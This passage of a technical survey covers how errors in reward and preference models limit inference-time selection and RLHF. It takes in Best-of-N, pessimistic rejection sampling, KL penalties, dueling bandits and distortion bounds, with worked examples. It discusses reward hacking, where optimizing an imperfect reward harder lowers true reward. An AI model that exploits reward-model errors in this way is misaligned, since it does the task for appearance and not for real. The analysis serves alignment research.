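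In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study this situation for a single prompt. Each response y has a probability π_ref(y) under the reference policy, a true reward r*(y), taken here to lie between 0 and 1, and an estimated reward r̂(y) from the reward model. The learner can draw responses from the reference policy and look up the probability and estimated reward of each one, and must then return one response.

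The quality of the reward model is its mean squared error on the reference policy's own responses:

ε² = average over y from π_ref of (r̂(y) − r*(y))².

Here, ε is therefore a root-mean-square error, not the largest error. It includes both misspecification error and estimation error, which have the same effect once there are no more ratings.

Regret compares the learner's expected true reward with that of some comparator policy π. The coverage coefficient of the comparator is

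C = average over y from π of π(y)/π_ref(y).

C is 100 if the comparator gives only responses that together make up 1% of the reference policy's responses, and keeps their relative proportions. C is an average of the density ratio, so it never exceeds the maximum ratio used for regression on logged data.

### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

Suppose the responses fall into 100 equally likely types. The reward model gives every response an estimate of 0. One type has a true reward of 0.5, and the others have a true reward of 0. The root-mean-square error ε is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. A comparator that always gives the rewarded type has C = 100 and earns 0.5. The learner can't tell the types apart by their estimated rewards, so if the rewarded type is equally likely to be any of the 100, it earns 0.005 on average, which is 0.495 less than the comparator and almost ten times ε below it. Unlike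 in the bandit with one rewarding action, searching for longer doesn't help, because the learner never observes a true reward.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for every reference policy. For any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient possible for that reference policy, there are a true reward, a reward model with error ε and a comparator with coverage of at most C for which the regret is at least

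¼ · √(C·ε²).

For C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.125.

The proof starts from the distribution q of the responses that the algorithm returns. The reward model is again constant. For any comparator π, the true reward can differ from the reward model in proportion to (π(y) − q(y))/π_ref(y), so that responses the comparator favours are better than estimated and responses the algorithm favours are worse. Scaled to a root-mean-square error of ε, this makes the regret exactly εS, where

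S² = Σ (π(y) − q(y))²/π_ref(y).

The remaining step is to find a comparator that makes S large. If the algorithm has moved far from the reference policy, so that q has a coverage coefficient above C/8, it may be following an error, and the comparator is the reference policy itself. Then S² is the coverage coefficient of q minus 1, which is at least C/16. If the algorithm has stayed close to the reference policy, it may be missing a better policy, and the comparator is a mixture of the reference policy and the policy that the reference covers worst, with a coverage coefficient between C/2 and C. Then S² is at least C/8. In both cases, the regret is at least ¼ε√C.

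(The printed proof sets the reward model to 0 and lets some true rewards be negative, although the setup requires them to be at least 0. The example with 100 types respects the range.)

If the reward model were within 0.05 of the truth on every response, the 2ε benchmark would limit the loss to 0.1, regardless of coverage. In the example, the error on the rewarded type is 0.5, and the average error is small only because that type is rare.

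Least squares on logged data had a factor of the same form, which disagreement-based regression removed by comparing candidate predictors. Here the learner has only one finished reward model, so it cannot make such comparisons.

### Why more samples can make Best-of-N worse

Best-of-N is the usual way to use a reward model without further training. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. N controls both how many good responses the learner finds and how exposed it is to errors in the reward model.

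Best-of-N can return a response only if that response is among the N draws, which has a probability of at most N·π_ref(y). No response is therefore more than N times as likely under Best-of-N as under the reference policy, so the mean squared error on the returned responses is at most Nε². Huang and colleagues combine this with the chance of missing good responses. Once N is at least of order C, up to a logarithm, they bound the regret by a constant times

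C·log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second increases. A version of their own three-response example shows the effect. A good response has a probability of 0.1 and a true reward of 1, which the reward model puts at 0.955. A misleading response has a probability of only 0.0005 and a true reward of 0.368, but an estimated reward of 1. All other draws give a useless response, whose true and estimated rewards are 0. The root-mean-square error is 0.02, and a comparator that always gives the good response has C = 10. The averages for Best-of-N are:

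| Samples (N) | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

With 50 samples, the learner almost always draws the good response and rarely draws the misleading one, but with 10,000 it almost always draws the misleading one and chooses it over the good one. The estimated reward keeps rising, so someone who watched only that number would see no reason to stop.

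Choosing N well prevents the decline but doesn't always achieve the best possible regret. Balancing the two terms gives a regret of order (Cε²)^(1/3), up to logarithms. For fixed C, this is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the unavoidable regret is proportional to ε. Ignoring constants and taking C close to 1, an error of 0.001 leads to a regret of about 0.01 with 100 samples, ten times the unavoidable 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N lets Best-of-N do better in general.

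Their hard instance has infinitely many responses, numbered from 1. The reference policy gives response i with probability 3/4^i. The comparator gives it with probability 1/2^i up to a large cutoff, and beyond that in proportion to the reference policy. With a cutoff of 20, the coverage coefficient is only about 7.7, although the largest density ratio is about a million. The comparator gives responses numbered 7 and above 1/64 of the time, while the reference policy gives them 1/4,096 of the time. An algorithm with N draws can return such a response with probability at most N/4,096, so it needs at least 64 draws to match the comparator. Halving the remaining shortfall takes twice as many draws, and each increase in N exposes Best-of-N to rarer errors.

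When the density ratio itself is bounded by some C_max, Best-of-N does much better. With N of order C_max·log(1/ε), its regret is of order ε√(C_max·log(1/ε)). For questions with right and wrong answers, if the comparator chooses only correct responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy, the density ratio is the same for all of them, so C_max equals C and a well-tuned Best-of-N is nearly optimal.

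*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward too hard must eventually reduce the true reward, and proposes a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the best stopping point.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues separate the two roles of N. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy that maximizes the estimated reward minus a penalty of β(C′ − 1)/2, where C′ is the coverage coefficient of the policy itself. The penalty is β times a distance from the reference policy called the χ²-divergence. The solution has a simple form:

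probability of y = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β).

Responses with estimates below the cutoff λ are never returned. Above it, the weight grows in proportion to the estimate, so a rare response remains fairly rare even if its estimate is very high. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws N responses and finds the λ for which their average weight, max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β), is 1.
2. It goes through a set of draws and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
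3. It returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a fresh draw from the reference policy.

A short calculation shows why the penalty works. The regret against a comparator is the sum of three parts. The reward model may underestimate the comparator, by at most ε√C on average. It may overestimate the learner's policy, by at most ε√C′. And the comparator may have a higher estimated reward than the learner, but by no more than β(C − C′)/2, since otherwise it would have been the better choice under the penalty. The terms in C′ are ε√C′ − βC′/2, which is never more than ε²/(2β), however large C′ is. The total is therefore at most

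ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

Setting β = ε/√C makes this 2ε√C, which is within a factor of 8 of the lower bound. The calculation assumes that the learner knows λ exactly. Huang and colleagues prove that estimating λ from samples changes the bound only by a constant factor if N is at least of order √C/ε, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that any algorithm matching the lower bound needs at least about 1/ε samples on some instances.

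In the three-response example, β is 0.0063 and λ is about 0.893. The policy gives the good response 99.15% of the time and the misleading one 0.85% of the time, which gives a true reward of 0.995. Extra samples only make the estimate of λ more accurate, so the reward doesn't fall to 0.37.

The learner still has to choose β, and the best choice depends on C and ε, which it usually doesn't know. If β is too small, the ε²/(2β) term dominates the bound. But for any fixed β, the bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so the learner can use all the computation it has. The actual reward may still decline somewhat if it starts better than the bound.

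### Experiments with language models

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry (from the MMLU test). They used small open language models and four reward models. For each question, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. A response scored 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

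The contrast was clearest for Mistral-7B. The table gives the percentage change in its accuracy, with standard errors, relative to returning a single random response. Both methods could use up to 8,192 responses.

| Task and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 25.4 ± 1.9 | 57.3 ± 1.8 | 53.2 ± 1.8 |
| GSM8K, Best-of-N | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 22.5 ± 2.1 | 58.3 ± 1.9 | 63.7 ± 1.8 |
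| MATH, pessimistic | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 46.2 ± 8.4 | 129.6 ± 11.6 | 91.4 ± 9.4 |
| MATH, Best-of-N | −20.1 ± 8.3 | 47.5 ± 9.1 | 133.1 ± 12.2 | 102.1 ± 10.3 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses was worse than choosing at random, and the pessimistic method avoided the damage. With ARMO-RM, the largest, Best-of-N was clearly better than the pessimistic method on GSM8K. On one GSM8K question examined in detail, ARMO-RM scored every incorrect response below the best correct ones. In such a case more samples can only help, and pessimism reduces accuracy for protection that isn't needed.

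Phi-3-Mini, another small model, showed the same pattern with OASST on GSM8K, where the change was −5.6% for Best-of-N and +0.9% for the pessimistic method. Many of the other differences, including most of those on MMLU, were within the margin of error.

The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because the table uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for Best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, Huang and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well. They attribute this to the scoring, since C_max equals C when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The experiments therefore confirm that Best-of-N's performance can decline, but they don't test the gap between ε^(2/3) and ε, which requires graded rewards. A small trial on open-ended questions, with 128 prompts and five repetitions, was too noisy to show which method was better.

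### Win rate instead of expected reward

Open-ended responses often have no numerical reward to measure, only judgments about which of two responses is better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, therefore change the goal to the win rate, the probability that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the reference policy. They also change the measure of error to the share of pairs of reference responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Ties count as half in both measures.

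By this standard, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If no response is more than M times as likely under the comparator as under the reference policy, the worst-case unavoidable loss is at most of order M times the pairwise error. For general comparators, the bound has an additional term for the part of their probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's, and the best M balances the two terms. The amplification factor is M instead of √M because the pairwise error is a frequency, not a root mean square.

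In the three-response example, the good response has a win rate of 0.95 against the reference policy, and the misleading one has a win rate of 0.90 because it beats the useless response. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples loses 0.63 in reward but only about 0.05 in win rate. Sriraman and Block explain that the constructions behind the lower bounds for expected reward rely on rare responses with unusual rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. So the win rate is a poor measure when the size of a mistake matters, because it treats a slightly worse response and a disastrous one alike if both lose the comparison.

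Too large an N can also reduce the win rate. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose that the learner draw N responses and return a random one from the best N/M. In the example, with M = 10 and N = 10,000, the learner picks from the top 1,000 responses, about five of which are misleading. Its loss is at most of order M times the pairwise error plus 1/N, plus the same term for poorly covered responses, so it can increase N freely once it has chosen M. Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² penalty can be worse than this method by any factor when the goal is win rate.

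*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces the reward model with an imperfect preference model, which estimates the probability that one response beats another. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats. The paper gives upper and lower bounds on the distance from this goal, both on the order of the preference model's error times a coverage coefficient.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

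When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually subtract a different penalty, the KL divergence from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. The regularized objective is

J(π) = average true reward under π − (1/η)·KL(π, π_ref),

so a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(η·r*(y)). If another policy π replaces this optimum π*, the loss in J is exactly (1/η)·KL(π, π*).

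This objective is much less sensitive to small errors. Suppose the reward model is within ε of the truth on every response, and the learner uses the policy that would be optimal if the reward model were correct. Let Δ = r̂ − r*, and consider the optimal policies for the rewards r* + tΔ as t goes from 0 to 1. The KL divergence of the learner's policy from π* is then

η² · (integral from 0 to 1 of t·Var_t(Δ) dt),

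where Var_t(Δ) is the variance of Δ under the policy for t. A quantity between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε², and the integral of t is 1/2. The loss in J is therefore at most

ηε²/2.

With ε = 0.1 and η = 5, this is 0.025, compared with 2ε = 0.2. A tiny error can switch the choice from one response to another when there is no penalty, but with a penalty, a small error changes the probabilities only slightly, and a slight change near the optimum lowers the objective very little. The 2ε bound also applies, and it is the smaller of the two once η exceeds 4/ε.

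The result requires a small error on every response. Suppose all responses have true and estimated rewards of 0.5, except one with a probability of 0.0004, whose true reward is 0 and estimated reward is 1. The root-mean-square error is 0.02. With η = 20, the KL-regularized policy multiplies the odds of the bad response by e^10, or about 22,000, and returns it 90% of the time. The average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.05. With the χ² penalty and β = 0.02, the policy returns the bad response only 1% of the time, because the weights grow linearly with estimated reward instead of exponentially. A stronger KL penalty would also prevent the failure in this example, but Huang and colleagues cite an earlier result that on some instances no choice of η achieves a regret of order ε√C.

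### Whether the penalty avoids the bandit lower bound

The bound ηε²/2 takes the reward model as given, whereas the factor √d in linear bandits comes from having to learn the model. Hong, Wang, Gu and Wang study this problem with a KL penalty in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. Their algorithm fits the rewards by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty and for the known misspecification error ε, and samples from the KL-regularized policy for the resulting estimate. For a class of |F| functions, they state that with probability at least 1 − p the regret in J over T rounds is of order

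η · [ D·log(|F|T/p) + Tε² ].

D is a complexity measure related to the eluder dimension. The first term is the estimation error, and the second is the misspecification error, which contains neither d nor D. This would mean that a learner loses only about ηε² per round, as if it had been given the best weights.

The bandit with one rewarding action provides a test. The following calculation is not in the paper. Let the reference policy be uniform over k actions, one of which has reward δ while the others have reward 0. The best value of J for a learner that knows the rewarding action is

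(1/η) · log(1 + (e^(ηδ) − 1)/k).

A learner that doesn't know the action can do no better on average than the reference policy, whose value, δ/k, is practically zero. Always playing one of the k actions incurs a penalty of (log k)/η, which exceeds the reward δ if η is below (log k)/δ. For the earlier instance with a million actions, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, this threshold is about 1,382. The last column of the next table shows the smaller of ηε²/2 and 2ε, which is the most a learner with the best weights would lose.

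| η | How often the regularized optimum plays the rewarding action | Loss in J without finding it | Bound with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 691 | 0.1% | 0.0000014 | 0.00035 |
| 1,382 | 50% | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| 2,763 | almost always | 0.0050 | 0.0014 |
| 13,816 | almost always | 0.0090 | 0.0020 |

The penalty changes the policy the learner is compared with, but it doesn't help the learner find the rewarding action. In the first row, the learner loses almost nothing by failing to find that action, but only because the regularized optimum hardly ever plays it either. That optimum misses 99.9% of the 0.01 available in unpenalized reward. Once η is well above the threshold, the optimum plays the action almost always, and the learner again needs about half a million tries on average to find it. By the third row, the learner loses 5ε per round until it finds the action.

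This also means the theorem can't hold as stated for very large problems. With a trillion actions, a million features and δ = 1, the construction allows ε to be about 0.015. For η = 2(log k)/δ, or about 55, the optimum has a value of about 0.5. If the rewarding action is placed at random, any learner has at least a 3/4 probability of not having found it after a quarter of a trillion rounds, in which case it has lost about 0.5 per round. The misspecification term in the theorem is only 0.012 per round, and the estimation term is negligible by then. The true loss is about 41 times the bound, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of features, so multiplying the bound by a constant can't fix it for all problem sizes.

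The problem appears to be in the proof step that sums the learner's uncertainty over all rounds. The learner must keep every function whose total squared difference from its fit is below some radius, and this radius must grow with Tε² so that the best function in the class isn't excluded. Hong and colleagues bound the sum of the squared uncertainties by D, but D measures uncertainty relative to the radius. The usual argument bounds the sum by D times the radius, which makes the misspecification term of order η·D·T·ε², up to logarithms. For problems with several steps, their general theorem assumes a bound on this sum.

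For a fixed set of actions in dimension d, the experimental designs from 2019 have a maximum error of ε(1 + √(2d)). Substituting this for ε in ηε²/2 gives a bound of order η·d·ε² on the loss in J when rewards are noise-free. At η = 2(log k)/δ, the instance with one rewarding action forces a loss of the same order, up to a factor of log² k.

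## Preference feedback: which lower bounds carry over

Raters often find it easier to choose between two responses than to score either one, so developers fit many reward models to comparisons. The usual model of how people choose is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each action a reward r(a) and assumes that a person prefers a to b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

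Two actions with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 0.01 raises the better action's chance of winning to 50.25%, a difference of 1 to 73%, and a difference of 5 to 99.3%.

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions each round and sees only which one wins. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, define a round's regret as the average loss of the two actions. They point out that if rewards are linear, the chance of winning depends only on ⟨φ(a) − φ(b), θ⟩, so a duel resembles a noisy query of a single action with features φ(a) − φ(b). When the linear model is exact, they prove regret of order √(dT) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, which is the usual order when the learner observes rewards.

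### Simulating a comparison with two rewards

The lower bounds for misspecified rewards assume that the learner observes rewards, but they carry over to comparisons because a learner that can query rewards without noise can simulate comparisons. To simulate a comparison of a and b, it queries both rewards, computes σ(r(a) − r(b)), and tosses a coin that lands heads with that probability. The outcome has the same distribution as a person's answer under the Bradley–Terry model.

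A reward-based learner can run any comparison-based algorithm by using two reward queries per comparison. So if every reward-based learner needs at least Q queries, every comparison-based learner needs at least Q/2 comparisons.

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) contains a published version of this argument for rewards that are always 0 or 1. The learner simulates a comparison by playing both actions and declaring the one with the higher reward the winner, with ties broken by a fair coin. Action a then wins with probability (1 + r(a) − r(b))/2, where r is the mean reward, so the win probability is linear in the reward difference rather than logistic. The paper uses this simulation to transfer the standard regret bound of order √(AT) for A unrelated actions to preference feedback. No published version appears to exist for misspecified rewards,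 so the application below is a new calculation.

The simulation can still work when the rewards are noisy. If each observed reward has independent standard Gumbel noise, choosing the option with the higher observed reward produces exactly the Bradley–Terry preference probabilities. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone model, which has a slightly different probability curve.

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) gives an older reduction in the opposite direction. It uses ordinary bandit algorithms to choose the actions for duels, which turns guarantees for reward feedback into guarantees for comparisons.

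### One paying action among fair coin flips

The √d lower bound uses an instance in which one of k actions has reward δ and the others have reward 0. The outcome of a comparison between two actions with reward 0 is a fair coin flip, so it reveals nothing to the learner.

Suppose the rewarded action is equally likely to be any of the k actions, and the learner makes m comparisons, which involve at most 2m different actions. If the rewarded action isn't among them, the learner can only guess, so its chance of naming the right action is at most (2m + 1)/k. To succeed with probability 0.9 among a million actions, it needs about 450,000 comparisons, half the number of reward queries it would need for the same probability.

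The features are the same as before, so in the earlier example with a million actions, where the best action has reward 0.01, a learner that can't search hundreds of thousands of actions still loses 10ε. The regret bound also carries over, because T duels consist of 2T plays. No learner can guarantee regret below 900 on these instances over 100,000 duels, compared with 950 over 100,000 rounds with observed rewards.

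This count assumes that the learner recognizes the rewarded action as soon as it appears in a duel, but an action with reward 0.01 wins only 50.25% of its duels against the others. For differences this small, one comparison carries a quarter as much information as one reward with noise of standard deviation 1, so the learner would need on the order of 40,000 duels per action instead of 10,000 plays. Since each duel tests two actions, searching all million actions would take on the order of 20 billion duels, about twice the number of noisy rewards needed.

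### What a comparison leaves out

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change any comparison, so the learner can identify only differences between rewards. That is enough for choosing the best action. But if a model is off by up to ε on each action, it can be off by up to 2ε on the difference between two actions, because it may overestimate one and underestimate the other. The 2ε benchmark already allows for this, so it stays the same.

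Large differences are a more serious problem, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends:

| Reward difference | Better action wins | Slope of the curve | Worse action wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1 in 3.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 1 in 149 |
| 9 | 99.988% | 0.00012 | 1 in 8,104 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 1 in 22,027 |

A learner can tell a reward difference of 9 from a difference of 10 only by observing upsets, where the lower-reward action is preferred, and these are extremely rare in both cases. The constant κ measures this difficulty as the largest value of 1/slope of the logistic function over all pairs of actions. If rewards lie between −S and S, κ can be about e^(2S), which is more than 22,000 for S = 5. Many earlier regret bounds for linear rewards are of order κd√T.

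Two papers from September 2026 remove κ from the leading term for general reward classes. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026), the learner chooses the pair of actions with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards and the uncertainty about their difference. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the learner takes the action that looks best, then picks an opponent that either also looks good or has an uncertain reward difference from the first action.

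Both approaches work because a learner that is doing well mostly compares good actions with each other. These actions have similar rewards, so the comparisons fall on the steep part of the curve. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preference feedback is then statistically as efficient as direct reward feedback.

The exponential factor remains in lower-order terms, which can still matter for many rounds. If we ignore all other factors, √T exceeds a κ of 22,000 only after about 480 million rounds.

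Both papers assume that the reward class contains the true reward, so neither bounds the amplification of ε. Misspecification may also cause large reward errors on the flat parts of the curve, where a small change in win rate corresponds to a large change in reward. If raters press the wrong button 1% of the time, an action whose reward is higher by 10 wins about 99% of its comparisons, and a learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model infers a difference of only 4.6.

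### A guarantee for misspecified rewards

If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the rewards don't vary too widely, the √d guarantee for a fixed set of actions also carries over. The derivation is short but appears to be unpublished.

The learner picks any action a₀ as a reference and compares it many times with each action in a near-optimal design. If action a wins a share p of its comparisons with a₀, then log(p/(1 − p)) estimates r(a) − r(a₀). The learner therefore knows the rewards of the design's actions up to measurement error and the unknown constant r(a₀).

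One option is to fit a linear model to the differences φ(a) − φ(a₀). The misspecification error is then up to 2ε, which doubles the guaranteed loss. A better option is to keep the original features and add a feature that always equals 1. Its weight absorbs the unknown constant, so the misspecification error stays at ε and the dimension rises only from d to d + 1.

Lattimore and colleagues prove their estimation bound for observations that may each be off by up to β. With the extra feature, every estimated reward difference from a₀ is within

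ε + (ε + β)√(2(d + 1))

of the truth, and the learner loses at most twice that. For 11,053 features and ε = 0.001, the loss approaches 0.30 as β shrinks, the same as with observed rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, making β as small as ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for each action in the design, up to a logarithmic factor. With a wider range of rewards, the number grows with κ.

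Comparisons therefore don't change the order of the amplification factor in this setting. The argument doesn't cover contextual problems, where a₀ and the design's actions may not be available in every round.

### Pooling people who disagree

A richer reward class can reduce ε, but it doesn't help if the model of how people choose is wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, no reward function fits preferences that form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles can arise because different attributes matter in different comparisons. Second, raters can have different preferences, and the paper cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix.

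In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this disagreement can reduce average utility. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β, which is unrelated to the measurement error above, determines how reliably users choose the response they like better. The aim is to maximize average utility, and the distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the learner's. The learner can have unlimited data, but only one comparison from each user.

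The lower bound also comes from an instance in which every comparison is split 50/50. When β = 5, one such instance has a minority of 19.9% of users who get utility 1 from a special response and 0 from all others. The majority get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from any other. The minority almost always votes for the special response, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, so it wins exactly half its comparisons. All the other responses are tied with each other as well.

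The special response has an average utility of about 0.20, and the others have about 0.08. Comparisons don't reveal which response is special, even when they include it, so with many responses a learner gets about 0.08. In the bandit where only one action gives reward, by contrast, the learner can find that action by including it in enough comparisons.

The loss is 0.12 although the reward class can represent every possible function, so ε is 0. No multiple of ε can bound a loss of this kind. As the majority's utility shrinks, the ratio approaches its worst value,

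(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that one method achieves this ratio. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a distribution over responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed distribution. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of the logistic curve at 0, and ℓ its average slope between 0 and β. Since the curve flattens out, the average win rate of x over y satisfies

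win rate − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · average utility of x − ℓ · average utility of y).

Let x be the NLHF distribution and y the distribution with the highest average utility. The left side is at least 0, so the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons and optimizes it. Without a limit on the distance from the reference policy, its distortion is at most (L/ℓ)²:

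| β | How often a user picks utility 1 over utility 0 | Unavoidable distortion, matched by NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion grows as people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

RLHF can do much worse with a KL limit. The following example, with β = 10, is based on the construction of Gölz and colleagues. One user in 5,000 gets utility 1 from response b and 0 from a and c. Everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b. Response b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.025% of the time versus 0.022%) because the few users who like b strongly prefer it to c. If nearly all comparisons in the data involve c, the fitted reward is higher for b than for a, although a's average utility is 500 times b's.

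This is harmless if the policy can produce c. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, the KL limit forces a choice between a and b, and RLHF chooses b. NLHF avoids the mistake by using the direct comparisons between a and b, which a wins 73% of the time. As with regression on logged data, the model fits the common cases well and the optimizer then relies on a rare one. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can grow exponentially in β in this way. They leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

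In a follow-up, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (October 2026) achieve the same optimal ratio for every group in a list of user groups at once, even when the groups overlap. They also prove that the lower bound holds at every sample size. More usefully, they show that a group's loss shrinks when its members agree. With unlimited data, the loss is at most (L/ℓ − 1) times the average utility that members give up by sharing one policy instead of each getting their favourite.

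In the example with the 20% minority, that sacrifice is 0.08, so the bound is 0.123, and the actual loss is 0.119. If everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is allowed to produce it, the bound is 0. Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Their method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

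### Biased feedback

Answers can also depart from the intended standard, for instance because annotators prefer longer responses or an automated rater has a flaw. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), M sources compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and each gives one answer in each of K episodes. The probability that a source prefers the learner's behaviour may differ from the ideal probability, but for each source these differences must add up to at most ω over all episodes. The paper measures regret in the ideal probability of beating the reference policy.

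Over K episodes with M feedback sources, worst-case regret is provably at least of order √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. The ω term comes from an example with two actions. One beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers with a fair coin flip. Each source's total bias is then at most ω, and the learner can't tell which action is better, so it loses ω/2 on average. With 10,000 episodes and ω = 100, the average regret is 50. Adding sources doesn't help, because they all have the same bias.

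For linear rewards and a known environment, their algorithm has regret of order

d√(K/M) + dω,

up to logarithmic factors. It gives less weight to episodes whose outcome was very uncertain when they occurred, because bias in those episodes can distort the fit most. A learner that pools all the answers and ignores the bias can have regret of order ω√K on some instances. The algorithm needs an upper bound on ω, and if the true bias exceeds it, the guarantee no longer holds.

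This theorem also covers a reward class that is too small if we treat the best linear reward as the ideal and the true reward as a biased source. Reward differences are off by at most 2ε and the slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so each probability is off by at most ε/2, and ω is at most Kε/2. The regret from misspecification is then of order dεK. Unlike the argument with a₀ and a design, this one doesn't require the learner to choose which pairs to compare, but its factor is d instead of √d, which for 11,053 features means 11,053 instead of about 105.

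The instance with one rewarded action improves the lower bound in the same way. The reference is an action with zero features and zero reward. The sources report preferences under the true rewards, and the ideal is the linear function that fits them to within ε. In the example with a million actions, the total bias over 100,000 episodes is at most 25. Until the learner tries the rewarded action, every answer is a fair coin flip, so on average it fails to choose that action in at least 95,000 episodes. Each of these episodes adds at least 0.00225 to the regret, measured in win probability, so the total is at least about 214, more than eight times ω.

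In general, this gives a lower bound of order √d·ω, up to logarithms, when there are enough actions. The remaining gap between √d·ω and dω may arise because a misspecified reward is wrong in the same way in every round, whereas the budget also allows bias that changes over time. For observed rewards, the best possible factor against tampering that changes from round to round is of order d. No published algorithm appears to achieve √d for comparisons in contextual problems with a misspecified reward.

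A different argument concerns feedback that is biased only in some situations. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on a hard subset, which makes up a fraction α of all situations. Let γ be the average loss from using the best policy for the wrong world. In the hard subset, the answers favour one side with probability 1/2 + b, and the favoured side depends on the world. After n queries, the loss in at least one world is at least

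(γ/4) · exp(−nα · 4b · artanh(2b)).

For α = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the bound is 0.11γ after 1,000 queries but less than 0.0001γ after 10,000. Because it shrinks exponentially as queries increase, it describes an estimation error and doesn't support the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

The paper's formal rule for the answers leads to a different conclusion. Under that rule, answers favour the truly better action with probability 1/2 + b in one world and 1/2 − b in the other. With two actions, the better action also switches between the worlds, so the answers have the same distribution in both. No number of queries can then distinguish the worlds, and the learner loses at least γ/2 in one of them. Gaikwad also gives an upper bound for a learner with an oracle that flags the hard situations. That bound fails too under the literal rule, because a learner that knows where the answers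 are biased still can't tell the direction of the bias.
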